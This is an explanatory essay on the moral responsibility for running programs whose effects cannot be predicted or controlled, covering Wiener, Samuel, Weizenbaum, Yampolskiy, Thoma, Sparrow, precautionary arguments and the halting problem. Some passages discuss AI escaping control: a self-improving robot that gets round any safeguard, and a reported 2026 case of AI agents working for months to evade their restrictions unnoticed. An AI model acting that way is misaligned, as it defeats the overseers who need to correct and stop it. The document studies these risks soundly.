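# Moral responsibility for programs whose effects no one can predict or control

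## What does the predictability principle say?

The predictability principle is the claim that it is wrong to run a program whose effects no one can predict or control. The name covers a family of arguments that philosophers, computer scientists and writers on AI safety have made since about 1960, in different words and with different strengths. The arguments rest on an ordinary rule, that people should not start a process they can neither foresee nor stop, and on the observation that programs easily become such processes. How much the rule forbids depends on what its terms mean, and some of them are vague.

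### What the words cover

Running a program means starting it, or leaving it on, where its output can change something. Writing the code does not count. Several people can run the same program. The developer builds or trains it, the operator puts it into service and the user gives it tasks, and each of them could have chosen not to. Training a learning system also counts as running a program, even if the effects never leave the laboratory.

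"Effect" is harder to define. It could mean the output alone (a number, a chess move, a message) or everything that follows from it. On the second reading, no new technology satisfies the principle. Weizenbaum (1972), in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, gave the example of the microscope. It let people see microorganisms, which prepared the way for the germ theory of disease and for Darwinism, and so helped to weaken the authority of the Church. Nobody in the mid-17th century could have foreseen any of that. A principle that ruled out the microscope would be of little use, so a defender has to mean something narrower, such as injury or loss that results from what the program does. Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, would probably have resisted this narrowing, since he thought the side effects of a technology mattered far more than its direct ones.

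A program's result can be fairly predictable even when its individual steps are not. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict which move it would make in a given position. If they had typed in a good move for each position themselves, it would have played no better than they did. But they had good reason to expect that its moves would steer the game towards a win. Anyone who calls a program unpredictable therefore needs to say whether they mean its individual steps or its result.

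Control is the ability to stop or redirect the program early enough to change its effects, so an off switch gives someone control only if they learn in time that they need to use it.

### Two readings of "or"

The phrase "cannot be predicted or controlled" is ambiguous. On a lenient reading, running a program is wrong only when no one can predict its effects and no one can control them. On a demanding reading, it is wrong when even one of these abilities is missing. The demanding reading therefore forbids everything the lenient one does, and a good deal more.

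A lottery machine and a missile show the difference. Nobody can predict which numbers the lottery machine will draw, but an attendant can switch it off at any moment. A missile on a fixed course behaves as its makers calculated, but nobody can call it back. The lenient reading permits both and the demanding reading forbids both, but the demanding reading's reason seems bad in each case. The lottery machine is harmless because everyone knows the range of things it can do. If firing the missile is wrong, it is wrong because of what the missile will hit, which the person who fires it knows.

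One case fails on either reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes a programmer who was experimenting with a computer worm, a piece of code that copies itself, when worms were new. He released it on the Internet, where it copied itself much faster than he had expected, and he soon lost control of the experiment.

The lenient reading is the more plausible of the two because prediction and control can substitute for each other. Someone who knows exactly what a program will do exercises all the control that matters by deciding whether to start it. Someone who can watch a program and halt it before it does damage has less need to predict what it will do. But the substitution fails if the prediction is wrong or if no warning comes before the harm.

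### Wrongness, blame and payment

The principle's two conditions come from the theory of moral responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts require that a responsible person had some control over the outcome, could consider the possible consequences, and acted freely. The control condition is that the person had enough control over the act or outcome, and the knowledge condition is that the person knew, or should have known, what the act could lead to. A driver whose brakes fail without warning has an excuse under the control condition, and a nurse who gives a drug from a mislabelled bottle may have one under the knowledge condition.

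The principle takes these conditions for blaming someone afterwards and makes them conditions for being allowed to act. If nobody could foresee or control a program's effects, nobody appears to be to blame for them, a worry that philosophers call the responsibility gap. Under the principle, the same facts are a reason not to start the program.

We therefore need to ask separately whether it was wrong to run the program, who is to blame for the harm, and who must pay for it. Someone could think it was wrong to release the worm but hesitate to blame the programmer, given how little anyone then knew about such programs. The encyclopedia entry attributes this hesitation to the computing ethicist Batya Friedman, who doubted that the programmer had been negligent if he truly did not anticipate the result. Whoever is to blame, the law sometimes makes people pay for harm without proof of fault. And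 someone who runs a dangerous program that happens to cause no harm owes nobody compensation, though running it may have been wrong.

Weckert (2001), in *IT Research and Development*, draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to make a related distinction between having caused something, being liable for it, holding a role, and having the capacity to choose. Under Weckert's own test, people are accountable for an event only if they caused it or knowingly let it happen, intended it or allowed it through neglect, and were free to choose. The predictability principle applies through the condition about neglect. Someone who neither wanted nor expected a harm can still be accountable for carelessness, and a defender of the principle will hold that it is careless to start a program whose behavior one cannot foresee or stop.

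### Wiener's condition

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), described an early version of the worry in a Chicago lecture in December 1959. *Science* published the lecture the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. In it, Wiener (1960) disputed the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and so must always remain open to human interference.

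His evidence came from games. After 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, programs that learned checkers from the record of their own play could beat the people who had programmed them. Those people might not have foreseen the programs' tactics or the weight they gave to different features of the board. He thought the makers of such programs already lacked fully effective control over them.

Wiener also made an argument about time. Even if people can in principle understand any machine they build, they may not be able to do so before the machine has finished its work, or within any given number of years. Criticism that arrives after the event prevents nothing, just as a driver who reacts too slowly has already hit the wall. Understanding of a machine should therefore grow *pari passu*, or in step, with its performance. Being able to change the machine's course is also not enough without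 timely information about what it is doing. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves and still be unable to stand, because the brain receives no signals about the body's position. Similarly, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may be bankrupt, with a warehouse of unsaleable bottles, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

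The bottle factory also illustrates the other half of Wiener's case, which concerns purposes. He retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation money for his son's death. He warned that a machine trained on war games could similarly win on points but sacrifice national survival, if the scoring rules did not match what the country wanted. People remember the paper for saying that we must make certain "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire" before we start a machine that acts too fast and too irrevocably for us to get the facts in time to interrupt it usefully.

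This demand is conditional. It counts against switching on a machine only if people cannot interrupt it in time and do not have its purpose right. That puts Wiener close to the lenient reading, but he asked for certainty about the purpose, whereas the principle requires a forecast of the effects. A chess programmer can be certain that a program aims at checkmate without knowing how it will get there. Wiener was also cautious about calling his demand moral. He described the problems of people and machines working together as "quasi-moral" and kept the phrase "directly moral" for the question of how scientists should act within the much slower process of science.

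### Samuel's reply, and who was right

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote the checkers program that best fitted Wiener's description, and he disliked Wiener's use of such programs as examples. He replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from occasional malfunctions "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He says that any intentions a machine seems to show are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer specified. He wrote that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

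The best evidence for settling the dispute is Samuel's own technical paper of July 1959. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* reported that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better than the person who wrote its program. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position by adding up numerical features of the board, each multiplied by a weight. Samuel supplied the rules, a sense of direction and a list of features that he knew to be incomplete and partly redundant. The program had to find the right weights by playing, and for many of the features Samuel did not know whether they should count for or against a player. Wiener was right on this point, because the weights that made the program good were not in it when Samuel started it. The slogan is true only if "put in" covers everything that a procedure will ever produce,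 and in that sense it doesn't help anyone predict what the program will do.

Samuel was right that the program had no will of its own, because the experimenter set its goal. The experimenter fixed the sign of one term in the scoring formula, the advantage in pieces, and Samuel described it as in effect one of the instructions defining the machine's task. If the experimenter reversed that sign, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which it tries to lose its pieces, and all its learning would make it better at losing them. Nothing in the process would detect the mistake.

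But Wiener's warning about purposes doesn't depend on machines having a will. The reversed sign is a small version of the monkey's paw story, in which the stated aim contains a small error and the program pursues it with growing skill. Samuel's reply does count against other passages in Wiener's paper, which compare intelligent machines to clever slaves and foresee them dominating their masters. But Samuel's confidence is harder to extend to present-day AI systems. His paper distinguished two approaches to machine learning. One was to train a randomly connected network by reward and punishment, and the other was to build a highly organised system to learn only certain specific things. He chose the second because he thought it far more efficient. It is easier to say what one has put into a system of that kind, but present-day AI systems owe more to the network.

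Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments on another of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) still complained of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. He thought that Wiener's followers were blaming the computer for human failings. He disagreed with Wiener less than he supposed, because Wiener addressed his demand to the people who choose the purpose.

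### Programs that nobody understands

In the 1972 essay, Weizenbaum quoted Wiener's remarks on delayed understanding and declared that the situation they described had arrived. But he described a different cause. His examples were very large programs rather than learning programs. They included the target selection systems used in Vietnam and the war games played in the Pentagon, which teams of programmers had assembled over many years from whatever techniques worked. By the time such a system came into use, most of its programmers had left, and no one person or small group could follow its workings. He contrasted these systems with Mathlab, a program that did applied mathematics on the basis of explicit theory. Unless the program had an error, a user who doubted one of Mathlab's answers was disagreeing with a piece of mathematics and could argue the point, which no one could do with the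 large systems.

This is a better answer to Samuel than anything about checkers. People had written every line of those systems, yet nobody knew what they contained. Weizenbaum concluded that people were now making decisions by rules no one knew explicitly, and that the rules had become nearly impossible to change, since any large alteration was likely to stop the whole system working. He added that responsibility had "altogether evaporated", because no human answered for what the machine produced any longer. This may have been an accurate description of how officials behaved, but it is doubtful as a moral verdict, and in the same essay he holds that computer scientists, like everyone else, are responsible for their actions and the consequences.

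Among these early writers, Weizenbaum comes closest to stating the principle outright, in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. In the passage that Weckert quotes, Weizenbaum names two kinds of computer application that people should either avoid altogether or approach with the utmost caution. He calls the first kind simply obscene. The second kind has "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects". Irreversibility is a failure of control, and the side effects must meet both conditions, so this is the lenient reading of the principle. The option of proceeding with caution makes it more lenient still.

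Weizenbaum's example, as Stephen Downes notes in a commentary on the book's argument, was automatic speech recognition. Weizenbaum expected nothing useful from it, but by 2001 Weckert could reply that it had become an important tool for people with certain disabilities. Benefits, like harms, can be hard to predict. Weckert also discusses the biologist David Baltimore, who argued in 1979 that nobody can forecast the results of research well enough to justify restricting it, though he granted that the argument weakens as research moves towards application. Weckert was not persuaded, since people must act on uncertain forecasts all the time. He proposed that researchers should be free to proceed until someone makes a prima facie case that the work is dangerous, after which the researchers must show that it is safe.

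Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, considered a rule about control alone, that "computers should never make any decisions which humans cannot override", and called it dubious. Suppose that computers drive cars with far fewer deaths than human drivers cause, and that the accident rate rises sharply whenever people take over. Moor argued that there would then be a persuasive moral case for not letting people take over. This is a difficulty for the demanding reading, under which the lack of an override would be enough to make it wrong to run the cars. A defender could answer that someone still controls the fleet, even if no passenger controls the car. Moor did want people to keep asking how competent a computer is and how anyone has shown it, but he rejected any general rule that ignored the consequences of following it.

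### Predictable to whom?

Bostrom and Yudkowsky give a reason for wanting predictability besides danger. When a program takes over work with a social dimension, such as deciding on mortgage applications, it should be predictable to the people it governs. They compare this to *stare decisis*, the legal doctrine that binds judges to follow precedent. Citizens need to know how courts will treat a contract before they sign it, though an engineer may find it odd to tie future decisions to past ones when improvement is possible. A lending program could be accurate, harmless on average and easy to switch off, and still fail applicants if none of them could tell what would count against them. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also foresaw that officials would find it convenient to blame such a program even if they could override it, because an official who overrides it and turns out to be wrong will be blamed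 personally.

They think it is too much to ask anyone to predict the particular actions of a general intelligence, one that works across many fields, including in situations its designers never imagined. They imagine an engineer who has no idea how his aeroplane will fly, or whether it will flap its wings, but assures people that the design is very safe. They concede that this sounds absurd, but doubt that any other kind of guarantee is possible for such a system. Its builders would have to verify what it is trying to do, since they could not check its behaviour in every setting. This repeats Wiener's demand about purpose, which is harder to meet than it was in 1960, when Samuel could find his program's purpose in the sign of a single term.

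## Why might it be wrong to run such a program?

Wiener and Weizenbaum thought it reckless to start a process that nobody can foresee or stop, but they said little about why it is wrong. Later writers have given at least four reasons. The program may expose people to risks they never agreed to, remove the chance to correct mistakes, cause deaths for which nobody can be held responsible, or do irreversible damage. If sound, some of these arguments support a ban on certain programs, while others support only a duty to take care.

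### Risks that nobody agreed to

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who has worked on AI safety for about 15 years, regards the release of advanced AI as an experiment on human subjects. Researchers who experiment on people need their informed consent, and he argues that in this case nobody could give it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Running the program exposes other people to a risk of serious harm.
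2. It is wrong to expose people to such a risk without their informed consent.
3. People can give informed consent only if someone can tell them what may happen to them.
4. If nobody can predict the program's effects, nobody can tell them.
5. So it is wrong to run the program.

Others also make the comparison with human experiments. Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* recalls the medical scandals that led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947 and the Belmont Report of 1979, which set rules for research on human subjects, and describes social media and generative AI as constantly experimenting on people. According to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*, Bengio, a leading AI researcher, said in November 2026 that humanity had become a guinea pig. He objected to the lack of independent oversight, which governments could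 supply. Yampolskiy's complaint is harder to address because, if step 4 is right, people have not consented and cannot, so asking them or holding a vote would not help.

He defends step 4 by pointing to how people test software. In an interview with the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he said that people testing a flight-scheduling program know which mistakes to look for, such as a departure after the date the traveller has to arrive, but people testing a program that does new physics don't, because nobody knows what it will invent.

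Volunteers in the first human trial of a drug can give informed consent even though nobody can list its side effects, as long as they understand how little anyone knows. But their consent covers only themselves, and they can usually leave the trial. Someone who runs a program that could affect millions of strangers can't ask them all, and the strangers may have no way to avoid its effects.

Step 2 is the main problem. Drivers expose every pedestrian they pass to a small risk of death without asking them. Doctors operate on unconscious patients, and each course of antibiotics they prescribe makes it slightly more likely that resistant bacteria will infect somebody else. All of this would be wrong if step 2 were true. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis, and it is central to Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff's 2012 survey of the literature on imposing risks. Virtually everything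 people do puts someone else at some risk, so in practice nobody can have a right never to be put at risk.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a test of fairness in place of consent. He holds that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Pedestrians, for example, bear a risk from traffic, but they also ride in ambulances and eat food that comes by lorry.

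Part of Yampolskiy's argument still holds despite this reply. Applying Hansson's test to a program requires some idea of what it will do and who will benefit, so an operator with no idea at all fails the test. However, a rough forecast may be enough to pass, and consent is no longer required. Developers and operators still have a duty of care to find out what they reasonably can about the risks, and not to leave the risks with one group of people and the benefits with another.

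### Should small risks be added together?

A driver may face a dangerous choice between two lanes once in a lifetime, while the developer of a driving program makes that choice in advance for every car that runs the program. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma argues that this difference affects which risks it is reasonable to take.

In one of Thoma's examples, a program that coordinates rescues has to choose which of two accidents to send a team to. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. The second option has the higher expected number of lives saved, 1.5 against 1. Thoma thinks many people would still choose the first, and that they would be neither irrational nor immoral. Her point is even clearer if the chance of saving three is only 34%.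 A program that maximises expected lives saved would still take the gamble, because the expected number is 1.02.

But suppose someone has to set the policy for 100 such cases at once. Always choosing the first accident saves exactly 100 people, while always choosing the second saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. The caution that seemed reasonable in a single case now looks excessive. Thoma's other example is a driverless car that can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Someone might choose to stay in lane to rule out killing two people, but over 100,000 such encounters, staying in lane kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200.

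Thoma concludes that developers should judge the risks one by one, allowing for the user's caution, if the program is choosing on behalf of an individual user. They should add the risks together if it is choosing on behalf of the developer or a regulator. Judging the risks one by one almost certainly leads to more deaths, but adding them together imposes choices that many users would reject and can be unfair to individuals. Thoma notes that the expected value is the same whether a harm falls on one particular person or a coin toss decides which of two people will suffer it.

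It seems right to add the risks together when judging whether a developer may release a program, since the developer makes all the choices at once. But Thoma's calculations assume that the probabilities are known and the cases are independent, and both assumptions may be false for an unpredictable program. Suppose that all 100 rescues depend on the same software, and that a hidden flaw would make them all fail together. Always choosing the second accident might then have a 50% chance of saving 300 people and a 50% chance of saving none. The average is still 150, but the gamble is as risky as it was in the single case. Copies of an AI system can share a flaw in this way. A large number of cases can therefore justify running a program with a known accident rate, but not one whose rate is unknown or whose copies might all fail at once.

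### Losing the chance to correct mistakes

Consent plays no part in the next argument, which would apply even if everyone affected had agreed to the risk:

1. A complex program will sometimes do things that its developers did not want.
2. People can limit the damage only if they can intervene in time.
3. The more control they hand over to the program, the less able they are to intervene.
4. It is wrong to give up this protection entirely when the damage could be serious and the benefits do not make up for the loss.
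5. So it is wrong to run a program over which people have given up all control.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, make a similar case in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They sort AI agents, meaning software that makes its own plans in settings where events are uncertain, into five levels according to how much the AI model decides instead of people.

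| Level | What the model does | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Produces output that has no effect on the program's course | Everything |
| Router | Chooses which of the available paths the program takes | How each function works |
| Tool call | Chooses a tool and the inputs to give it | What functions the program performs |
| Multi-step agent | Chooses the next step and whether to continue | What functions exist |
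| Fully autonomous agent | Writes and runs new code | Nothing |

Mitchell and her co-authors collected claims about agents from research papers, product descriptions, industry surveys and news reports. They grouped the claimed benefits and risks under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and examined how each changes with the level of autonomy. Some risks are present at every level, since a language model can get a fact wrong even as a simple processor. Autonomy makes such errors worse, because a multi-step agent can build one mistake on another. Individually safe steps can also cause harm in combination.

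They see a sharp change in security at the top level, where an agent writes its own code and might open a breach that its developers never thought of. At the four lower levels, developers control the code that the agent can use, so they can, for example, stop it from communicating with outsiders.

Mitchell and her co-authors found no clear benefit in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms. They would accept semi-autonomous agents, and they think people should always keep some control, even over an artificial general intelligence. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the warning systems and discovered the error.

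Their analysis of values is a reasoned survey and includes no count of accidents at each level of autonomy. It also lists efficiency and assistance as possible gains from more autonomous agents. The claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit must therefore mean that semi-autonomous agents could provide most of these gains, which may be true but needs evidence.

The scale's top level is also defined inconsistently. In the text, a fully autonomous system can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", but the table requires only that it write and run new code. A coding assistant that runs its own scripts in a sealed test environment meets the table's definition, even though its user can stop it at any moment. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of such scales, says that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, which is plausible only under the text's stricter definition.

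*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a scale that fits the argument better. Its five levels are defined by the user's role as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision separate from the agent's capability, so the same coding assistant is more autonomous if its user only watches than if the user has to approve each step. Correcting mistakes depends on whether someone can intervene in time, and who wrote the code is a poor guide to that.

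In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy makes the stronger claim that complete control is impossible. In one of his proofs, someone gives an AI system the order "Disobey!". Obeying that order means disobeying, so the system fails to follow an order whatever it does. This shows only that no system can carry out every order, including self-contradictory ones. The argument about correcting mistakes requires much less control, only that an order to stop works. Yampolskiy himself accepts that people could trade some of a system's capability for some control, and that such a system could be very beneficial and carry limited risk.

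A serious objection to the argument is that human intervention can cause harm too. Moor imagines cars that crash more often when people take over. People corrected the 1980 false alarm, but only because they had separate warning systems and enough time to compare them. A tired supervisor with one screen and three seconds might have made matters worse. Supervision can also exist in name only. In The Great Simplification interview, Yampolskiy said that in 2026 thousands of AI agents worked together for four months to get round the restrictions on them, and that nobody noticed for months.

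These objections are more about how people should keep control than whether they should. The argument supports banning systems that nobody could stop before they did serious harm, unless the benefits are large and cannot be achieved any other way. For other systems, it supports a duty to provide a means of correction and to check that it works.

### Deaths that nobody answers for

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that it would be wrong to use weapons that choose their own targets. Andreas Matthias had described the responsibility gap for learning machines three years earlier, and Sparrow drew a conclusion from it about war:

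1. It is permissible to kill people in war only if someone can justly be held responsible for their deaths.
2. If a sufficiently autonomous weapon kills someone unlawfully, the candidates are its programmers, the officer who sent it and the weapon itself.
3. None of them can justly be held responsible.
4. So it is wrong to use such a weapon.

Sparrow defends step 3 by considering the programmers, the officer and the weapon in turn. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon would sometimes attack the wrong targets, and the more it learns for itself, the less its choices can be attributed to them. The officer ordered the weapon into battle but did not choose the target, and the order did not determine which target the weapon chose. Sparrow thinks the weapon cannot be held responsible either, because holding someone responsible involves being able to punish them, and a machine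 that cannot suffer cannot be punished. He bases step 1 on respect for the enemy, arguing that those who kill people in war owe it to the dead to have somebody answer for the killing.

Applying this argument to programs in general would require a broader version of step 1, which would forbid any activity that might kill people without anyone being to blame. Ordinary accidents count against that version. An anaesthetist may do every recommended test and still lose a patient to an allergic reaction that nobody could have expected. An earthquake stronger than any on record may bring down a well-built bridge and kill people on it. Nobody is to blame for these deaths, but it was not wrong to operate on the patient or to build the bridge. People judge whether such activities are acceptable by how likely death is and what the activity is for. Whether somebody will be to blame afterwards seems to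 matter much less.

Sparrow could reply that these are accidents, whereas killing in war is deliberate. Unlike people who build a bridge, those who send out a weapon intend it to kill, and they ought to be able to say who decided that a particular person should die, and why. This reply seems right to me to the extent that deliberate killing calls for a justification that accidents do not.

 It also limits the argument to weapons. A medical program that kills a patient by mistake is much more like the bridge.

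Even for weapons, the argument's conclusion gives us a reason to doubt step 3. If using the weapon is wrong, then an officer who knowingly uses it does wrong, and others can blame the officer for using it. We blame drunk drivers for the deaths they cause, even though they could not steer properly at the time, because they chose to drink and drive. If we can blame the officer for the weapon's killings in the same way, step 3 is false. To keep step 3, Sparrow would have to say that the officer is to blame for taking the risk but not for the deaths, and explain why the drunk driver is different.

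Sparrow's argument also depends on how much it matters to have someone to blame. Suppose an autonomous weapon would kill half as many civilians as soldiers would. A civilian in the war zone might prefer the lower risk of death to knowing that someone would answer for it. The argument therefore supports a ban on a narrow class of weapons at most, and only if respect for the dead outweighs the lives saved. For other programs, the concern about blame supports a duty to decide, before a program starts, who will supervise it and who will answer for its failures.

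### Damage that nobody can undo

The last argument concerns who has to prove what. The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas gave an early version in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), which was about modern technology in general. He held that when the stakes are high enough, people should give more weight to a forecast of disaster than to a forecast of benefit, because nobody has the right to gamble with the existence of humanity. Applied to programs, the argument is:

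1. Some programs might cause a catastrophe that nobody could reverse.
2. Nobody can learn from the first failure of such a program in time to prevent the harm.
3. So whoever wants to run it must first show that it is safe, and nobody else has to show that it is dangerous.
4. If nobody can predict or control its effects, nobody can show that it is safe.
5. So it is wrong to run it until someone can.

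In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy explains the second step by contrasting an existential catastrophe with a hacked account. Someone whose account is hacked gets a new password and credit card, but there is no second attempt after an existential catastrophe, so the developers would have to get the most complex software ever written right the first time. He has since added that testing may come too late, because a sufficiently capable system could be dangerous before anyone decides whether to release it. If so, whoever trains the system bears the burden of proof, as does whoever deploys it.

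Some precautionary principles are stricter than others. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This allows governments to act on incomplete evidence but does not require anyone to prove that an activity is safe. The Wingspread Statement of 1998, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists drew up, places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Weckert's rule for research falls between the two, since it shifts the burden only after someone has made a prima facie case for danger.

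In *Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI*, the historian Michael Bess argues that nobody should create autonomous machines that can redesign themselves until people are "completely certain" that they would be harmless. He imagines a robot that uses each improvement to its design to make further ones, and within weeks becomes something its makers don't recognise. He says people could control such a machine if it lacked real autonomy, though it would then be of limited use, but a machine with real autonomy would eventually find a way round any safeguard.

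This requirement is too strict, since nobody is completely certain that a new vaccine or bridge is harmless. Bess also treats autonomy as all or nothing, whereas Mitchell et al. and Feng et al. describe several degrees of it. He assumes that an intelligent machine would want to escape its safeguards. It might, but a machine that can get round a rule does not necessarily have a reason to.

The most important reply to the precautionary argument is that not running a program can also lead to deaths. If a program could find cancers that doctors miss, some patients will die while its developers try to prove that it is safe, and those deaths are irreversible too. In Thoma's car example, a regulator who insisted on the option that never risks killing two people at once would cause about 100 extra deaths in every 100,000 encounters. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that a strong precautionary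 principle is paralysing for this reason, because it counts against regulation as well as against the activity regulators want to stop.

A defender of delay can answer that the two kinds of loss differ in scale. Deaths during a delay are permanent, but the survivors can still decide to run the program later, whereas a catastrophe that kills everyone leaves nobody to reconsider. This answer works only when there is a serious reason to expect such a catastrophe. Being able to imagine one is not enough, since people can also imagine catastrophes that would follow from waiting, such as a pandemic that a more capable program would have stopped.

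Yampolskiy also answers that most of the benefits don't require the dangerous kind of program. He would let developers train a system only to predict how proteins fold, and would have them work through diseases one at a time. If narrow systems can do most of the useful work, a ban on general ones would give up fewer benefits than it seems to. But Mitchell and her co-authors report that supporters of general AI expect it to help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Nobody has shown that a collection of narrow systems would do as well.

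The precautionary argument gives the best support for a ban, but only on programs that might plausibly cause an irreversible catastrophe, and only until someone can show that they are safe enough. For a program whose worst failure is local and repairable, the losses from delay count as much as the harm it might cause, and the argument requires only reasonable care.

Berlinski's *Is the AI control problem insoluble?* quotes a passage in which Yampolskiy recommended considering limited moratoriums and partial bans, and held that people could still make AI safer in proportion to their efforts. But by September 2026 he was calling for a permanent ban on general superintelligence, a system more capable than all humans combined. His general rule is "don't create something you don't control", but he applies it to things that could kill large numbers of people, and he is happy for developers to build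 narrow tools.

He wants the ban to be permanent because he thinks no amount of further work could show such a system to be safe. Interviewers often quote him as putting the chance of human extinction above 99%. This figure expresses his belief that controlling a superintelligence forever is impossible, in the way that a perpetual motion machine is impossible. He told The Great Simplification that it is not an estimate based on the properties of any particular model.

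## Can anyone know in advance what a program will do?

Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, implying that it is impossible in principle and that more effort won't help. In 1936 Alan Turing and Alonzo Church separately proved a limit of this kind for programs. They showed that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish running. It follows that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever do harm. But both results are about methods that have to work for every possible program, and they imply much less about any one program that somebody has written.

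### The halting problem

A program is a finite list of instructions. Some programs finish, or halt, like one that adds two numbers and prints the total. Others run forever, like one that keeps adding 1 to a number. It can be very hard to tell which kind a program is. For example, a short program could search for positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, such that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, and halt if it finds them. Pierre de Fermat claimed in about 1637 that there are no such numbers, which would mean the program never halts. Mathematicians took until the 1990s to prove him right. Watching the program run would not have settled the question, because a program that has not halted yet might still halt later.

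The halting problem is to find a single method that gives the right answer for every program and every input. The usual proof that there is no such method goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is a program, Checker, that takes any program together with an input and always correctly outputs "halts" or "runs forever".
2. The text of a program is itself data, so a program can have its own text as its input.
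3. Use Checker to build another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program P and uses Checker to find out what P does when given its own text. If Checker outputs "halts", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If Checker outputs "runs forever", Contrary halts.
4. Now run Contrary on its own text. If Checker outputs "halts" for this case, Contrary runs forever. If Checker outputs "runs forever", Contrary halts. Checker is wrong either way.
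5. So Checker cannot exist.

Anyone who had Checker could write Contrary in a few lines, so the problem must be with Checker, even though Contrary may seem like a trick similar to Yampolskiy's order "Disobey!".

Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that any such question about a program's results is undecidable, unless the answer is the same for all programs. Under Rice's theorem, for example, no general method can tell whether a program accepts exactly one password, or whether two programs always give the same results. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as how many lines it has.

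### From halting to harm

Suppose someone claims to have a harm checker, a program that correctly outputs, for every program, whether running it would ever harm anyone. Take any program Q, and build a new program that does two things in order:

1. It simulates Q in isolation, so that nothing Q does can affect the outside world.
2. If the simulation ends, it opens the floodgates of a dam above a town.

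The simulation is harmless, and the new program opens the floodgates only if the simulation ends. The program therefore does harm exactly when Q halts, so running the harm checker on it would show whether Q halts. Since Q could be any program, the harm checker would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so no harm checker can exist.

The proof holds even when the harm is clearly defined. Everyone knows what opening the floodgates would do, but no general method can determine whether the program will ever open them.

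*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this argument to a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human. The paper argues that containing such a machine would require a program that decides whether the machine will harm anyone, stops it if so, and otherwise lets it run. Whether the machine will cause harm is undecidable, so no such program can exist.

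This conclusion depends on their assumptions that the machine can simulate any program, that its input is the state of the world, which may be arbitrarily complex, and that at least one of its operations harms people. They accept that people can verify simpler software, such as programs for scheduling trains. But they think a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not work within the limits that make simpler software easy to verify.

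Alfonseca and his co-authors use a contest between very small programs to show how quickly programs become harder to analyse as they grow. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a table of rules for each of its internal states. A busy beaver is a machine that starts with a blank tape and leaves the most symbols on it before halting, among machines with the same number of states. The best five-state machine then known ran for 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had proved that about 40 others would run forever. The record six-state machine ran for more than 10^36,534 steps. Alfonseca and his co-authors think it reasonable to assume that a superintelligent machine would be even harder to analyse.

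In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the remaining five-state cases and proved that no five-state Turing machine that halts runs longer than the longest-running one already known. The busy beaver question is undecidable in general, but people can answer it for machines of a given size if they find the right proofs.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge made a similar point in its reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The theorem is about arbitrary programs, CSER noted, but people want to know about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict, just as Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER also rejected the assumption about simulating any program, since engineers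 could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program too, but people have reasons for choosing which ones to follow. CSER accepted that complex AI systems may still be unpredictable in practice.

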